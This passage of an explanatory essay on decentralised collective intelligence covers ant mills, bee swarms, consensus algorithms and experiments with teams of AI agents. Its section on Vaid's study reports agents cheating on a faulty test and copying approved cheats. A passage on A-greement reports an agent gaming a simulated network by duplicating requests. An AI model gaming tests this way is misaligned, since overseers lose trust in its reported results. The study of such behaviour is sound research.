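Decentralised systems can also fail badly. Army ants are almost blind and find their way by following the scent of the ants in front. If part of a column loses the main trail and its front runs into its own tail, the ants may walk in a circle until many die of exhaustion. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described such a circle, about 370 metres round, which took an ant two and a half hours to complete.

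Each ant follows a rule that nearly always works, but every lap strengthens the scent, which makes the next lap more likely. The circle is an attractor, and like the farmers' overpumping, it benefits none of those who keep it going.

Circling can sometimes be useful. Small green worms on some European beaches also circle, and *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* suggests that the movement draws in more worms until they form a dense mat, which helps them catch sunlight. So an observer who sees only the pattern can't tell whether it helps the animals in it.

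A leader would save the ants only if she knew the way, because if she were lost they would all follow her in circles. Honeybees are better protected because their dances fade, so a bad site loses support unless new scouts inspect it and approve. Supporters of other sites can also interrupt the dances. The ants' trail lacks these checks as long as the ants keep walking. A website that ranks articles by how many people have already read them works rather like the trail. It would be more like the swarm if it gave old clicks less weight and asked some readers to judge articles without seeing the ranking.

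### What the members have in common

The bees' method depends on honest scouts. Most workers never reproduce, and their genetic survival depends on the queen's success, as *Optimal foraging and the information theory of gambling* notes of social insects. A scout that exaggerated the merits of a damp hole would therefore harm her own family.

If a town chose the site for a new hospital the way a bee swarm chooses a nest, with local landowners as the scouts, each landowner would promote his own field the most and try to silence anyone who promoted another. The amount of promotion would depend on how much each landowner stood to gain, and success in silencing rivals would depend mostly on who was most forceful. Firms already do something like this with advertisements and lawsuits. An AI agent that loyally served one of the landowners would do the same things faster.

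American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006) presents the choice of a nest as a case of the old problem of turning individual preferences into a group decision. The bees' case is easier than the one people usually face, because scouts want roughly the same kind of home and disagree because they have seen different holes. The three countries with the research ship had seen all the ports and still wanted different ones. Arrow required a rule that works for every combination of preferences, but bees need only a rule that works for the preferences bees actually have.

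Natural selection also improved the rule. Swarms that chose badly often died in the winter, so those that chose well left more descendants. Wilson thought a system needs this kind of selection, but a global brain can't get it by competing with others because, as Edmonds observed, there is only one internet. Honeybees are therefore good evidence that a system can choose well without a centre, but weak evidence that a self-organising system will.

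Goertzel's analogy has the same weakness. A brain's cells share their genes and die together, so a region that broadcasts a message has nothing to gain by deceiving the others. The AGI at the centre of the global brain and the people around it would have no such ties to one another.

Even the bees in a hive and the cells in a body don't share all their interests. Some honeybee workers lay their own eggs, which other workers usually eat, and cancer cells multiply at the body's expense. But people and firms start with far more conflict. Developers might give AI agents a substitute for common ancestry by training them to value the same outcome. Such agents could use the bees' method without a centre, as long as they didn't all make the same mistakes. A network of agents with competing owners would need a procedure that works even when some members lie, which honeybees have had little reason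 to evolve.

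## How computers agree without a permanent leader

Computer scientists have worked on procedures like this since around 1980, because the machines behind banks and websites can't rely on one another either. They crash, their messages arrive late, and occasionally one sends false information. The results show with unusual precision when separate machines can act as one without a permanent leader.

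### Five servers and one kidney

Suppose five hospitals share a list of requests for transplant organs. Each hospital has a server with its own copy, so the list survives if one or two servers fail. One hospital requests a kidney for patient P, and another requests the same kidney for patient Q. The patient whose request comes first on the list gets it. Each server can apply this rule by itself, and all five will get the same result as long as their lists have the same entries in the same order.

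Servers A to E could fill each position on the list by majority vote. A majority of five is three, and any two groups of three share at least one server, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. If each server votes only once for each position, the shared server can't vote for both patients, so P and Q can't both come first.

But the vote can get stuck. If A and B vote for P, C and D vote for Q, and E has crashed, neither patient has three votes. The servers then have to try again, and the hard part is doing so without ever reversing a decision that a hospital has already acted on. The usual solution is a leader that the other servers can replace.

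### Replacing a leader

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a popular method, as a simpler alternative to the older standard, Paxos. Raft's leader puts requests in order, copies them to the other servers, and treats each one as final once a majority of servers has it. The leader also sends regular signals, and a server that receives none for a while starts a new election, votes for itself and requests votes from the others. A server needs a majority to win, and each server votes at most once per election, so two servers can't win the same election.

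Suppose A is the leader and puts P's request first:

1. A copies the entry to B and C. Three servers now have it, so it is final, and A confirms it to the hospital.
2. A crashes before D and E receive the entry.
3. E's timer runs out first, and E requests votes. D votes for E, but B and C refuse because their lists are more up to date. E has only two votes.
4. B's timer runs out next. C, D and E vote for B, which becomes the leader.
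5. B copies the entry to D and E. When A restarts, it receives the number of a later election and becomes an ordinary member.

A final entry is on a majority of the servers, and a new leader needs votes from a majority. At least one voter therefore has the entry and will refuse a candidate whose list is out of date. If A had copied the entry only to B, then C, D and E could have elected a leader without it, and Q might have got the kidney. But in that case A would not have confirmed anything to P's hospital.

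Each timer is set to a random length, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server system and measured how long it took to get a new one. When every server waited for exactly the same time, they kept splitting the vote, and elections took more than ten seconds. With up to 5 milliseconds of randomness, the median time without a leader fell to 287 milliseconds. Raft therefore has a server in charge nearly all the time, but it can keep working after losing any particular leader.

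### Sharing out the leader's job

A method called Egalitarian Paxos has no leader. Whichever server receives a request organises the agreement on it, and another server takes over if that one fails. The servers need to agree on the order of two requests only if they conflict, so a request about a kidney in Leeds and one about a liver in Lisbon can go in either order.

*Making Democracy Work* (Ryabinin, Gotsman and Sutra, 2025) gives an example with five servers that fits the kidney well. Server A sends P's request to the others, and B, C and D reply that they have received no conflicting request, so A can make it final at once. Meanwhile, E sends out Q's request. C and D reply that they already have P's, so E marks Q's request as coming after P's and confirms this with a majority in a second round. Every server will then handle P's request first.

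This works because the two groups of servers that reply must overlap, and any server in both groups will report whichever request it received first. If different servers receive the requests in different orders, each request can end up marked as coming after the other. The servers then all break the tie the same way, using the requests' identification numbers.

Servers can agree without a permanent leader, but such systems are more complex and have been harder to get right than those with one. Sutra found a bug in Egalitarian Paxos that could make the servers' answers contradict each other. Although researchers had cited the original 2013 paper more than 500 times, Ryabinin and colleagues later found that the procedure for taking over from a failed server could also get stuck. They published a simpler version and proved that it works.

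### When agreement can take forever

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves a limit on these methods. It considers machines that have to agree on either 0 or 1. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take any length of time. The machines can't use clocks to detect a failure, so they can't tell a crashed machine from a slow one. If even one machine may crash, any method that uses no randomness and never produces conflicting decisions could run forever without reaching a decision.

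The proof has two steps. The first shows that at least one set of starting values allows either result. If all five servers start with 0, their starting values can be changed to 1, one server at a time. If every set of starting values allowed only one result, changing a single server's value would at some point switch the result from 0 to 1. But if that server crashes before it sends anything, the other four can't distinguish the set before the change from the set after it, so they reach the same decision from both. At least one of those two sets must therefore allow either result.

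The second step shows that as long as the result is open, the network can always time the delivery of the next due message so that the result stays open. If the network keeps doing this, it eventually delivers every message, but the machines never decide.

This would take extraordinarily bad luck, or an opponent who controlled the network. Fischer and colleagues pointed out that practical systems can avoid the problem by making assumptions about timing or using randomness. Most make assumptions about timing. Gilbert and Lynch write in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that these systems generally assume the network will eventually work well for long enough, and that they need more than half of the machines to keep running. Raft depends on timing only to make progress, so late messages can delay its decisions but can't make them conflict.

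If the computers make random choices, they could in principle go on forever without agreeing, but the probability of that is zero. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that 20 in a row fail is about one in a million.

Randomness also helps against deliberate attacks. If everyone knows which machine is the leader, an attacker can disable it, then its replacement, and so on. *Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues, 2026) has several leaders make proposals at once. The machines vote on the proposals they have received before a lottery determines which leader takes priority. With two honest leaders and an attacker who can disable one machine at a time, each round has at least a 50% chance of success, so a decision takes at most two rounds on average. The method in *A Lightweight Approach for State Machine Replication* (Cachin, Dou and colleagues, 2025) also withstands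 attacks on key servers, if the attacker blocks no more than a fixed fraction of them.

### Machines that lie

The servers described so far fail only by stopping. Computer scientists used to assume that three machines could still agree if one of them sent out false information, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that they can't. The same researchers later retold the problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* as a story about an army with traitors among its generals, which is why such faults are called Byzantine. The argument also applies to servers.

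Suppose A has to pass on its hospital's choice of patient to B and C, which then compare what they received:

| | A sends B | A sends C | C reports to B that A sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest, C lies | P | P | Q |
| A lies, C is honest | P | Q | Q |

In the first case, B has to record P, because A is honest and sent P. B receives the same messages in the second case, so it has to record P there too. By the same reasoning, C has to record Q in the second case, so the two honest servers have different records.

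A fourth server, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send one another the value they received from A, and each records the majority value. If A sends P to B and C but Q to D, all three end up with two Ps and a Q, so they record P. If A sends all three the same value but D misreports it, B and C each have two correct values and one false one, so they record the value A sent.

In general, tolerating $f$ liars takes at least $3f + 1$ machines, which means four for one liar, seven for two, and 100 for 33. Abraham and colleagues explain that a decision then needs $2f + 1$ votes, and any two sets of $2f + 1$ voters share at least $f + 1$ machines. At least one of these must be honest, and it won't vote for two conflicting decisions. With four machines, a decision needs three votes, and any two sets of three voters share at least two machines, only one of which can be a liar.

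Digital signatures make lying harder, since C can't forge a message from A. Signatures allow smaller groups when the machines can tell that a message is missing, but not when it might just be late. In Abraham and colleagues' system, the machines sign every message, and the group still needs $3f + 1$ machines.

The formula is less reassuring for AI agents built on the same model, since a trick that corrupts one may well corrupt them all.

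### Broken cables and long distances

Suppose a broken cable cuts A and B off from C, D and E. The larger group can carry on because it has a majority. But if a hospital asks A whether the kidney is still available, A must either withhold an answer or risk giving an outdated one. No design can avoid this choice, because no updates from C, D and E can reach A.

Computer scientists call it a trade-off between availability and consistency. Consistency here means that the servers respond as if there were a single up-to-date copy of the list, which is narrower than the consistency of beliefs and preferences that concerned Pettit. The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed the trade-off in 2000. It is usually summarized as a rule that a system can have only two of consistency, availability and tolerance of splits, but Brewer later called that summary misleadingly simple. Designers can plan for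 splits and compromise between consistency and availability. Gilbert and Lynch add that different parts of a system can make different choices. An organ register should refuse to answer when it is cut off, but it does little harm if the hospital's visiting hours are a day out of date.

Distance slows agreement even when nothing is broken. Light in an optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world, so a question and its answer take at least 200 milliseconds. If each decision depended on the last, a system that had to consult the far side of the planet every time could make at most five decisions a second. Servers in one building can often agree hundreds of times a second. The global system could record thousands of unrelated requests at once, but that wouldn't speed up a long chain of reasoning.

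*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called A-greement that reduces these delays. It lets nearby servers answer questions about the record. A leader orders most changes, but changes to rarely used entries bypass it. In simulated worldwide networks of five or nine servers, the average delay was 12% shorter than with the fastest existing method when half of the requests changed the record, and 33% shorter when only 5% did. So a system can use a leader for some decisions and not for others. A global brain could similarly leave most decisions to nearby machines and seek worldwide agreement only when one choice rules out another.

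### Who sets the rules

An AI agent designed A-greement, wrote its software and produced a computer-checked proof that its answers would never contradict one another. This took about 24 hours and cost roughly $200. The project also found four previously unknown flaws in existing methods, one of which could make servers process conflicting requests in opposite orders.

However, people decided what the agent had to prove, and they rejected some of its work. At one point, it reduced the measured delay by sending each request twice. Burgelin and colleagues removed this trick, which exploited the random delays in the simulated network and would hardly help in a real one.

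These decisions matter because the servers' unity comes from their protocol, the set of rules they all follow. They can work without a permanent leader only because every honest server already counts votes and breaks ties the same way. If D and E treated two votes as a majority, they could give the kidney to Q while A, B and C gave it to P.

The servers must also agree on the list of members, because it determines what counts as a majority. Suppose the register started with A, B and C, and is now adding D and E. If A and B have not yet received the new list, they are a majority of the old three and can elect one leader, while C, D and E are a majority of the new five and can elect another. Raft prevents this by requiring majorities of both the old list and the new list during the change. This lets the servers agree on when a change takes effect, but somebody still has to decide whom to admit,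 and a person who could add servers freely could soon control every vote.

Whoever can change the protocol therefore has a good deal of power over a leaderless network. A software company that updated all five servers could move its customers to the front of the list, and the servers would agree on the new order as reliably as on the old one. This is like the power of Goertzel's vocabulary servers. It is usually looser than a central AGI's control, because the company doesn't have to know about any particular kidney and the hospitals can refuse the update. Heylighen is right that a network can act as one without a machine in charge, but it still needs some way to settle its rules.

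A shared record also leaves the members' goals unchanged, so both hospitals still want the kidney. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define a bad plan. A protocol like Raft doesn't check whether the entries contradict each other. If a political party used it to record a tax cut, higher spending and a ban on borrowing, every server would store the same contradictory programme.

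The record could contain a goal, though. If the hospitals had agreed on how to weigh their patients' needs, as in Harsanyi's theorem, they could record the weights as the first entry, and every server could use them to choose between P and Q. The network would then have a common explicit goal without any one server being in control. This works because each entry has the same effect on every server. Researchers have begun to study teams of language models as distributed systems too, but two AI agents could read the same entry, such as "treat the neediest patient first", and choose different patients.

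## Experiments with centralised and decentralised teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents are messier than groups of servers because their members write to each other in ordinary language, misread instructions and sometimes make things up. But researchers can build the same team with and without a leader, give both versions the same job, and compare the results. Nobody can do that with the global brain, so these experiments are the most direct test available of whether a centre helps.

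### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made one of the broadest comparisons. They work at Google and MIT, and they compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- an independent team, whose members work alone before a final step joins their answers together without checking them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and combines them;
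- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another until they reach a consensus;
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator but also lets members talk to each other directly.

They tried all five arrangements with nine models on four sets of tasks, and with eight of those models on two more sets, which makes 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent had to itself. On five of the six sets, the average success rates were roughly as follows:

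| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

The results ranged from centralised teams doing 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to independent teams doing 70.0% worse on planning. On web research, decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent, while centralised teams did barely better. On the sixth set of tasks, which were jobs on a computer's command line, centralised teams did 19% worse than a single agent.

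The task mattered far more than whether a team had a leader. The success rates of centralised and decentralised teams in the table never differ by more than about five percentage points, but replacing one agent with either kind of team could raise the success rate by 28 points or lower it by 29, depending on the task.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. Planning is harder to divide in Minecraft, a game in which players make objects out of raw materials. A single agent made a wall out of a rock called diorite by looking up the recipe and putting six pieces on the crafting grid. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the wall, although only the third job was necessary.

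Goertzel's case for concentrated attention looked strongest for work that is hard to divide. The Minecraft tasks are a small example of such work, and a single agent working alone did best on them. Teams of agents did worse under a leader than when they debated. This is a good reason to leave a problem with one agent if one agent can handle it, but it doesn't help with problems too big for any single agent.

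The fixed budget also put teams at a disadvantage, because every message used computing that could have gone into reasoning. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a decentralised team 26, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. But someone with an urgent problem could pay for more computing.

Kim and colleagues' most reliable finding was that teams gained little once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This isn't a strict rule, since decentralised teams still gained slightly on the office tasks. The study used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. If the finding still holds, one agent should now be enough for many of these tasks, and teams should be most useful for harder ones.

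They also tried to predict success from the model's ability, the number of tools and how the team communicated. Their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in results they had set aside to test it. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of those cases, but it predicted success rates poorly on an unfamiliar kind of task. It therefore gives some guidance on how to organise a team for familiar work, but very little on how to organise a global brain.

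One smaller result fits poorly with Goertzel's proposal to put an exceptionally capable mind at the centre. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on the web research tasks. For all three companies' models, centralised teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong workers than with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% when every member was strong.

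### Errors and contradictions

A centre looks more useful for catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that, compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors come from the transcripts and measure how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused. A single agent failed about half the tasks, and by the share of tasks failed, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factors also did little to predict success once the formula accounted for everything else.

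Kim and colleagues also counted logical contradictions, such as an agent asserting something and later denying it, which is the closest their study comes to testing consistency. The rate was 16.8% in independent teams, 11.5% in decentralised ones and 9.1% in centralised ones, while single agents ranged from 12.3% to 18.7%. Most of the improvement over independent teams therefore came from members checking each other's work, which doesn't require a leader, with a bit more from the orchestrator.

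### Assigned jobs and chosen jobs

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured speed instead. They gave teams of up to five identical agents programming projects with 20 parts each, such as a library of mathematical functions. In some projects, 18 parts were independent of one another, while in others, 16 depended on other parts, so the agents had to do much of the work in order.

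Amdahl's law, an old result about computers, sets a limit on how much a team can gain. If a fraction $p$ of the work can happen at the same time, $n$ agents can finish it at most

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

times as fast as one. Five agents can therefore be about 3.6 times as fast when 90% of the work can happen at once, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% can. The teams mostly stayed below these limits, and gained most on the projects that were easiest to divide.

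In the first experiment, the researchers decided in advance which agent would do which part. In the second, the agents had to choose for themselves. The median speedup was 1.36 with assigned parts and 0.88 without. At those speedups, a project that takes one agent an hour would take a team about 44 minutes with assigned parts and 68 minutes if it had to organise itself.

Agents in the self-organising teams interfered with each other's work. Two agents would write to the same file at once, one would replace a teammate's finished file, or an agent would start on a part before the parts it depended on were ready. The self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 for the teams with assigned parts. The self-organising teams also exchanged more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked but finished nothing.

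Self-organising teams coped better with slow members, however. When one agent stalled, others could take over its work. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.4 seconds in these teams and 2.6 seconds in the others.

The central control behind this result came from the researchers, not from an agent. They had designed the projects and knew exactly which parts depended on which, whereas a leading agent would have had to work this out and might have got it wrong. The self-organising teams also lacked the kind of rules that let servers manage without a permanent leader. For example, a shared list that gave each file to the first agent to claim it would have stopped two agents from writing to it at once. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that it helps to settle who does what before starting, but much weaker evidence that somebody has to be in charge.

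Agents that divide work among themselves also need to know what each of them is good at. *DecisionBench* (2026) tested how well agents delegate. When they had no information about each other, they sent a job to the right agent only 14.2% of the time. This rose to 29.5% when they could look each other up in a directory, so they still usually chose the wrong agent. With the directory, the work cost less and its quality stayed about the same.

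### Between the two

Most real organisations have some central control and some freedom, which raises the question of whether a mixture works best. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system with a setting that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a question goes to a centralised team, whose leader plans the work, chooses the workers and reviews what they produce. At 1, it goes to AgentNet, Yang and colleagues' decentralised system.

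At every setting in between, a coordinator divides the question into parts and sends each part to one of the two teams at random. From 0 to 0.5 the parts are small, and the chance that a part goes to AgentNet rises from zero to 100%. Above 0.5 the parts are larger, and the chance starts again from zero. At 0.25, therefore, half of the small parts go to AgentNet, and at 0.75 half of the large ones do.

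Peng and colleagues tried 15 settings on five collections of questions, with five agents that all used the same model. They tested one collection, MMLU-Pro, twice, because the agents remembered earlier practice and the researchers wanted to see whether its subject mattered. The accuracies were:

| Questions | Fully centralised | Fully decentralised | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 22% | 95% | 95% (fully decentralised) |
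| AIME (competition mathematics) | 62% | 48% | 67% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on similar questions | 71% | 64% | 85% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level problems) | 56% | 55% | 73% |
| SMFR (reasoning) | 24% | 4% | 41% |

No setting was best everywhere. An intermediate setting did best in five of the six cases, but Peng and colleagues warn that mixing the two teams may not be the cause. The best setting in the first MMLU-Pro test sent every part of the question to AgentNet, and the best setting on SMFR sent practically every part to the centralised team. Both settings divided the question first, which may be why they did best.

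The intermediate settings also all had a centre, since the coordinator split up the question and assembled the answer. This resembles the octopus, whose brain chooses the action and leaves the details to the arms. The arrangement worked well for exam questions, which somebody else has already chosen and stated clearly. The differences between settings are also less certain than they appear in the table, because Peng and colleagues ran each setting only two or three times.

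### Whether the extra information did it

One team may beat another because it has more information, rather than because it is better organised. For example, if an orchestrator sends three agents to read three different reports, the team may answer a question better than a single agent that read only one. The single agent might have done equally well if it had read all three.

If two teams differ in both organisation and information, no one can tell from their results alone which made the difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that most comparisons have this problem, and credit Ao and colleagues with the underlying proof. Kim and colleagues avoided much of the problem by giving every arrangement the same tools and budget.

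Nechepurenko and Shuvalov kept the model, tools and prompt template the same and varied only how the agents were organised. They let total computing differ because some arrangements need more. The agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the probability of 100 events that people had bet on at Polymarket, an online prediction market. The outcomes became known only after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them, and the agents could not search the web.

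The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens scores 0.3² = 0.09, and lower is better. The averages were:

| Organisation | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
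| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

After the standard correction for multiple comparisons, none of the ten differences was statistically significant. The orchestrator cost three times as much as a simple average and did no better. On the questions every team answered, the gap between the two was so small that confirming it would take more than a million questions.

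Discussion until everyone agreed scored worst, which suggests that unanimity shouldn't be treated as a sign of good judgment. Bees avoid this mistake by having each scout inspect a site herself. When agents settle on a common number, the group can lose most of what the dissenters knew.

The market itself scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the teams. But the comparison is unfair to the agents, because people who bet on Polymarket can read the news. The result fits the general point that information may matter more than organisation.

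### Goals that came from outside

All these teams were small. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents, and the other researchers mostly used five or fewer. More importantly, the researchers set every team's goal and decided what counted as success. An orchestrator could divide the work of writing a financial report among its workers, but it could not decide whether the report was worth writing.

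The comparisons are therefore much better evidence about coordination than about how goals form. They can't show whether a central AGI would give a global brain a common goal, as Goertzel hopes, or whether a large network would develop its own goals, as Schneider expects. It makes more sense to investigate those questions by looking for behaviour that nobody assigned to the agents.

### Cheating that spreads

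*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found some behaviour of this kind in models from the second half of 2026. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. He instructed them not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

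When agents based on one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. The teams' instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. When Vaid showed this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, so the sentence, rather than the teamwork itself, caused the extra cheating.

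Teamwork did matter once a cheat appeared in the record. If the record labelled a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This is harmful stigmergy, because the agents learned how to cheat from the traces their teammates had left.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and none of it was labelled as accepted. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11% of the others cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, the rate was 44%, compared with 2% for the rest. Each agent that copied a cheating neighbour made the next agent more likely to cheat, much as army ants end up walking in circles by following one another.

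The central authority in these experiments made things worse, so the results don't show that such networks need one. Its "accepted" label came from an automatic check that relied on the faulty test. In one experiment, an honest teammate warned the others about the test. Even after the warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record only showed the cheat.

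A competent authority helped, but not enough to stop the cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed visible in the record, and about a third of the agents that then saw one cheated anyway. Warnings from neighbours worked fairly well where no official approval contradicted them. In the networks where honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%.

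None of this shows that the networks had formed a goal. The agents were already trying to pass the tests, because the researcher had asked them to, and cheating was a way to do it. When the 256 agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated, so the network did not keep returning to cheating. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted, although Vaid did not try this model in the large networks.

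### Roles that nobody assigned

Division of labour is a more encouraging kind of unplanned behaviour. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied it with a guessing game for ten agents. Each agent picks a number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

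The game is hard because similar agents react the same way. Suppose the target is 50 and ten agents each guess 6. The total of 60 is too high, so everyone drops to 4. Now the total is 40, which is too low, so everyone goes back to 6. If only half had dropped to 4, they would have hit the target. People usually solve the game by settling into different roles.

Riedl wanted to know whether a group was more than a collection of separate agents. One of his tests calculates

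$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is how far the group's total is from the target in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, and $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $S$ is positive, the group's error now predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when counted one by one. That would be a sign that the whole has a pattern that isn't visible in any single member.

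He ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a personality and an occupation, and 200 in which the agents also had to think about what the others might do. All three kinds passed the test on average. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence depends on pooling hundreds of groups.

Groups with plain instructions remained chaotic. Giving the agents personalities made their habits more stable, and one agent explained its guess by citing its experience of corralling cattle. When the agents also thought about one another, their roles became more distinct and the group's behaviour stabilised. A sentence in the prompt was enough to get them to take on roles, although nobody had told them which ones to take.

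However, the more organised groups did not win significantly more often. Groups were more likely to succeed only when their agents both complemented each other and worked towards the same goal. Agents can also think too much about each other. Those based on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to interpret the group's feedback.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's experiment to illustrate how researchers should test whether a team is greater than the sum of its parts. A group can meet this sensible standard without having a goal of its own. Riedl's agents, for example, developed their own way of working together to reach a target he had set.

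### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, comes closer to a network without a common task. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. This makes Moltbook a reasonable place to check whether enough conversation between machines can produce a common mind by itself.

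*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found very little sign of socialization. The agents posted constantly but ignored feedback from the community and hardly affected one another. What they wrote about seemed to depend on their underlying model or original instructions. No agent kept a large following for long, and the community had no shared memory of its influential figures. When agents mentioned such figures, they often made the references up.

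The network's average behaviour quickly became stable, but stability alone does not make it an implicit goal. The average behaviour of many independent agents tends to be stable anyway, much as the average height of the people in a busy station hardly changes during the day. To show that Moltbook had an implicit goal, somebody would have to disturb the average and see whether the agents acted to restore it.

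Agents on Moltbook also coordinated poorly, succeeding at only 6.7% of cooperative tasks in a study by Yee and Sharma cited in *Governance by Design* (2026). *Governance by Design* warns that the algorithm that chooses which posts agents see may make the agents appear to interact more than they do.

Vaid's agents readily copied each other, while those on Moltbook barely reacted to one another. This is probably because Vaid's agents were all working on the same problem and could see code that passed the test they were failing, whereas agents on Moltbook have no comparable reason to change their views. If so, connecting billions of agents will not be enough to unify them, but giving them all the same score to improve might spread behaviour among them very quickly.

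Moltbook is still a weak test of how goals form. Its agents ran on the models of early 2026, and observers disagree about how much of the activity is the work of people. Each agent also starts with instructions from its owner, so if a common goal appeared on such a network, it would be hard to tell whether the agents had formed it together or a few owners had given it to them.

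## Would one explicit goal make a global brain safer?

Even if a global brain can think well without a common goal, people might want to give it one to keep it from doing harm. One such suggestion is the "global AI nanny", which Goertzel described in detail in 2011 and which appears in the abstract that IEET reposted in 2013.

### The AI nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AGI that would keep the planet under control for up to 200 years. During that time, people would work out how to reach the Singularity safely. The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which he considered a modest lead. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a vast number of robots, and be able to reach the world's robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best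 achieve its goals, which Goertzel listed roughly as follows:

- keep its goals as programmed, and avoid rapid changes to its own intelligence;
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals;
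- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

This is a much more forceful centre than a conscious theatre or a vocabulary server. Goertzel thought it might be necessary because he assumed that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that as it advances, small groups can do more damage and people are less able to prevent it. He also assumed that a nanny would be easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to bring about a good Singularity, and that a permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable. The last assumption fits poorly with *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), in which he also considered a nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever.

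Goertzel didn't always picture the guardian as a separate machine. The subtitle of Goertzel (2004), *AI Buddha versus AI Big Brother*, mentions a "Global Brain Singularity Steward Mindplex".

Goertzel calls the nanny "odious", compares it with government, and says that a large part of his personality rebels against it. He admits that the nanny would need something like a world government, since either the most powerful states would have to cooperate or somebody would have to install it without asking. He replies only "Oops" when he imagines a person spotting a fatal flaw just after the launch, too late to undo the mistake.

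Some of the goals offer less protection than they seem to. If a "strong majority" means two-thirds, the nanny could do something that five billion of the world's eight billion people opposed. And after 200 years it would hand control to another AI, and people would get it back only if that AI gave it to them.

### One decision-maker at the top

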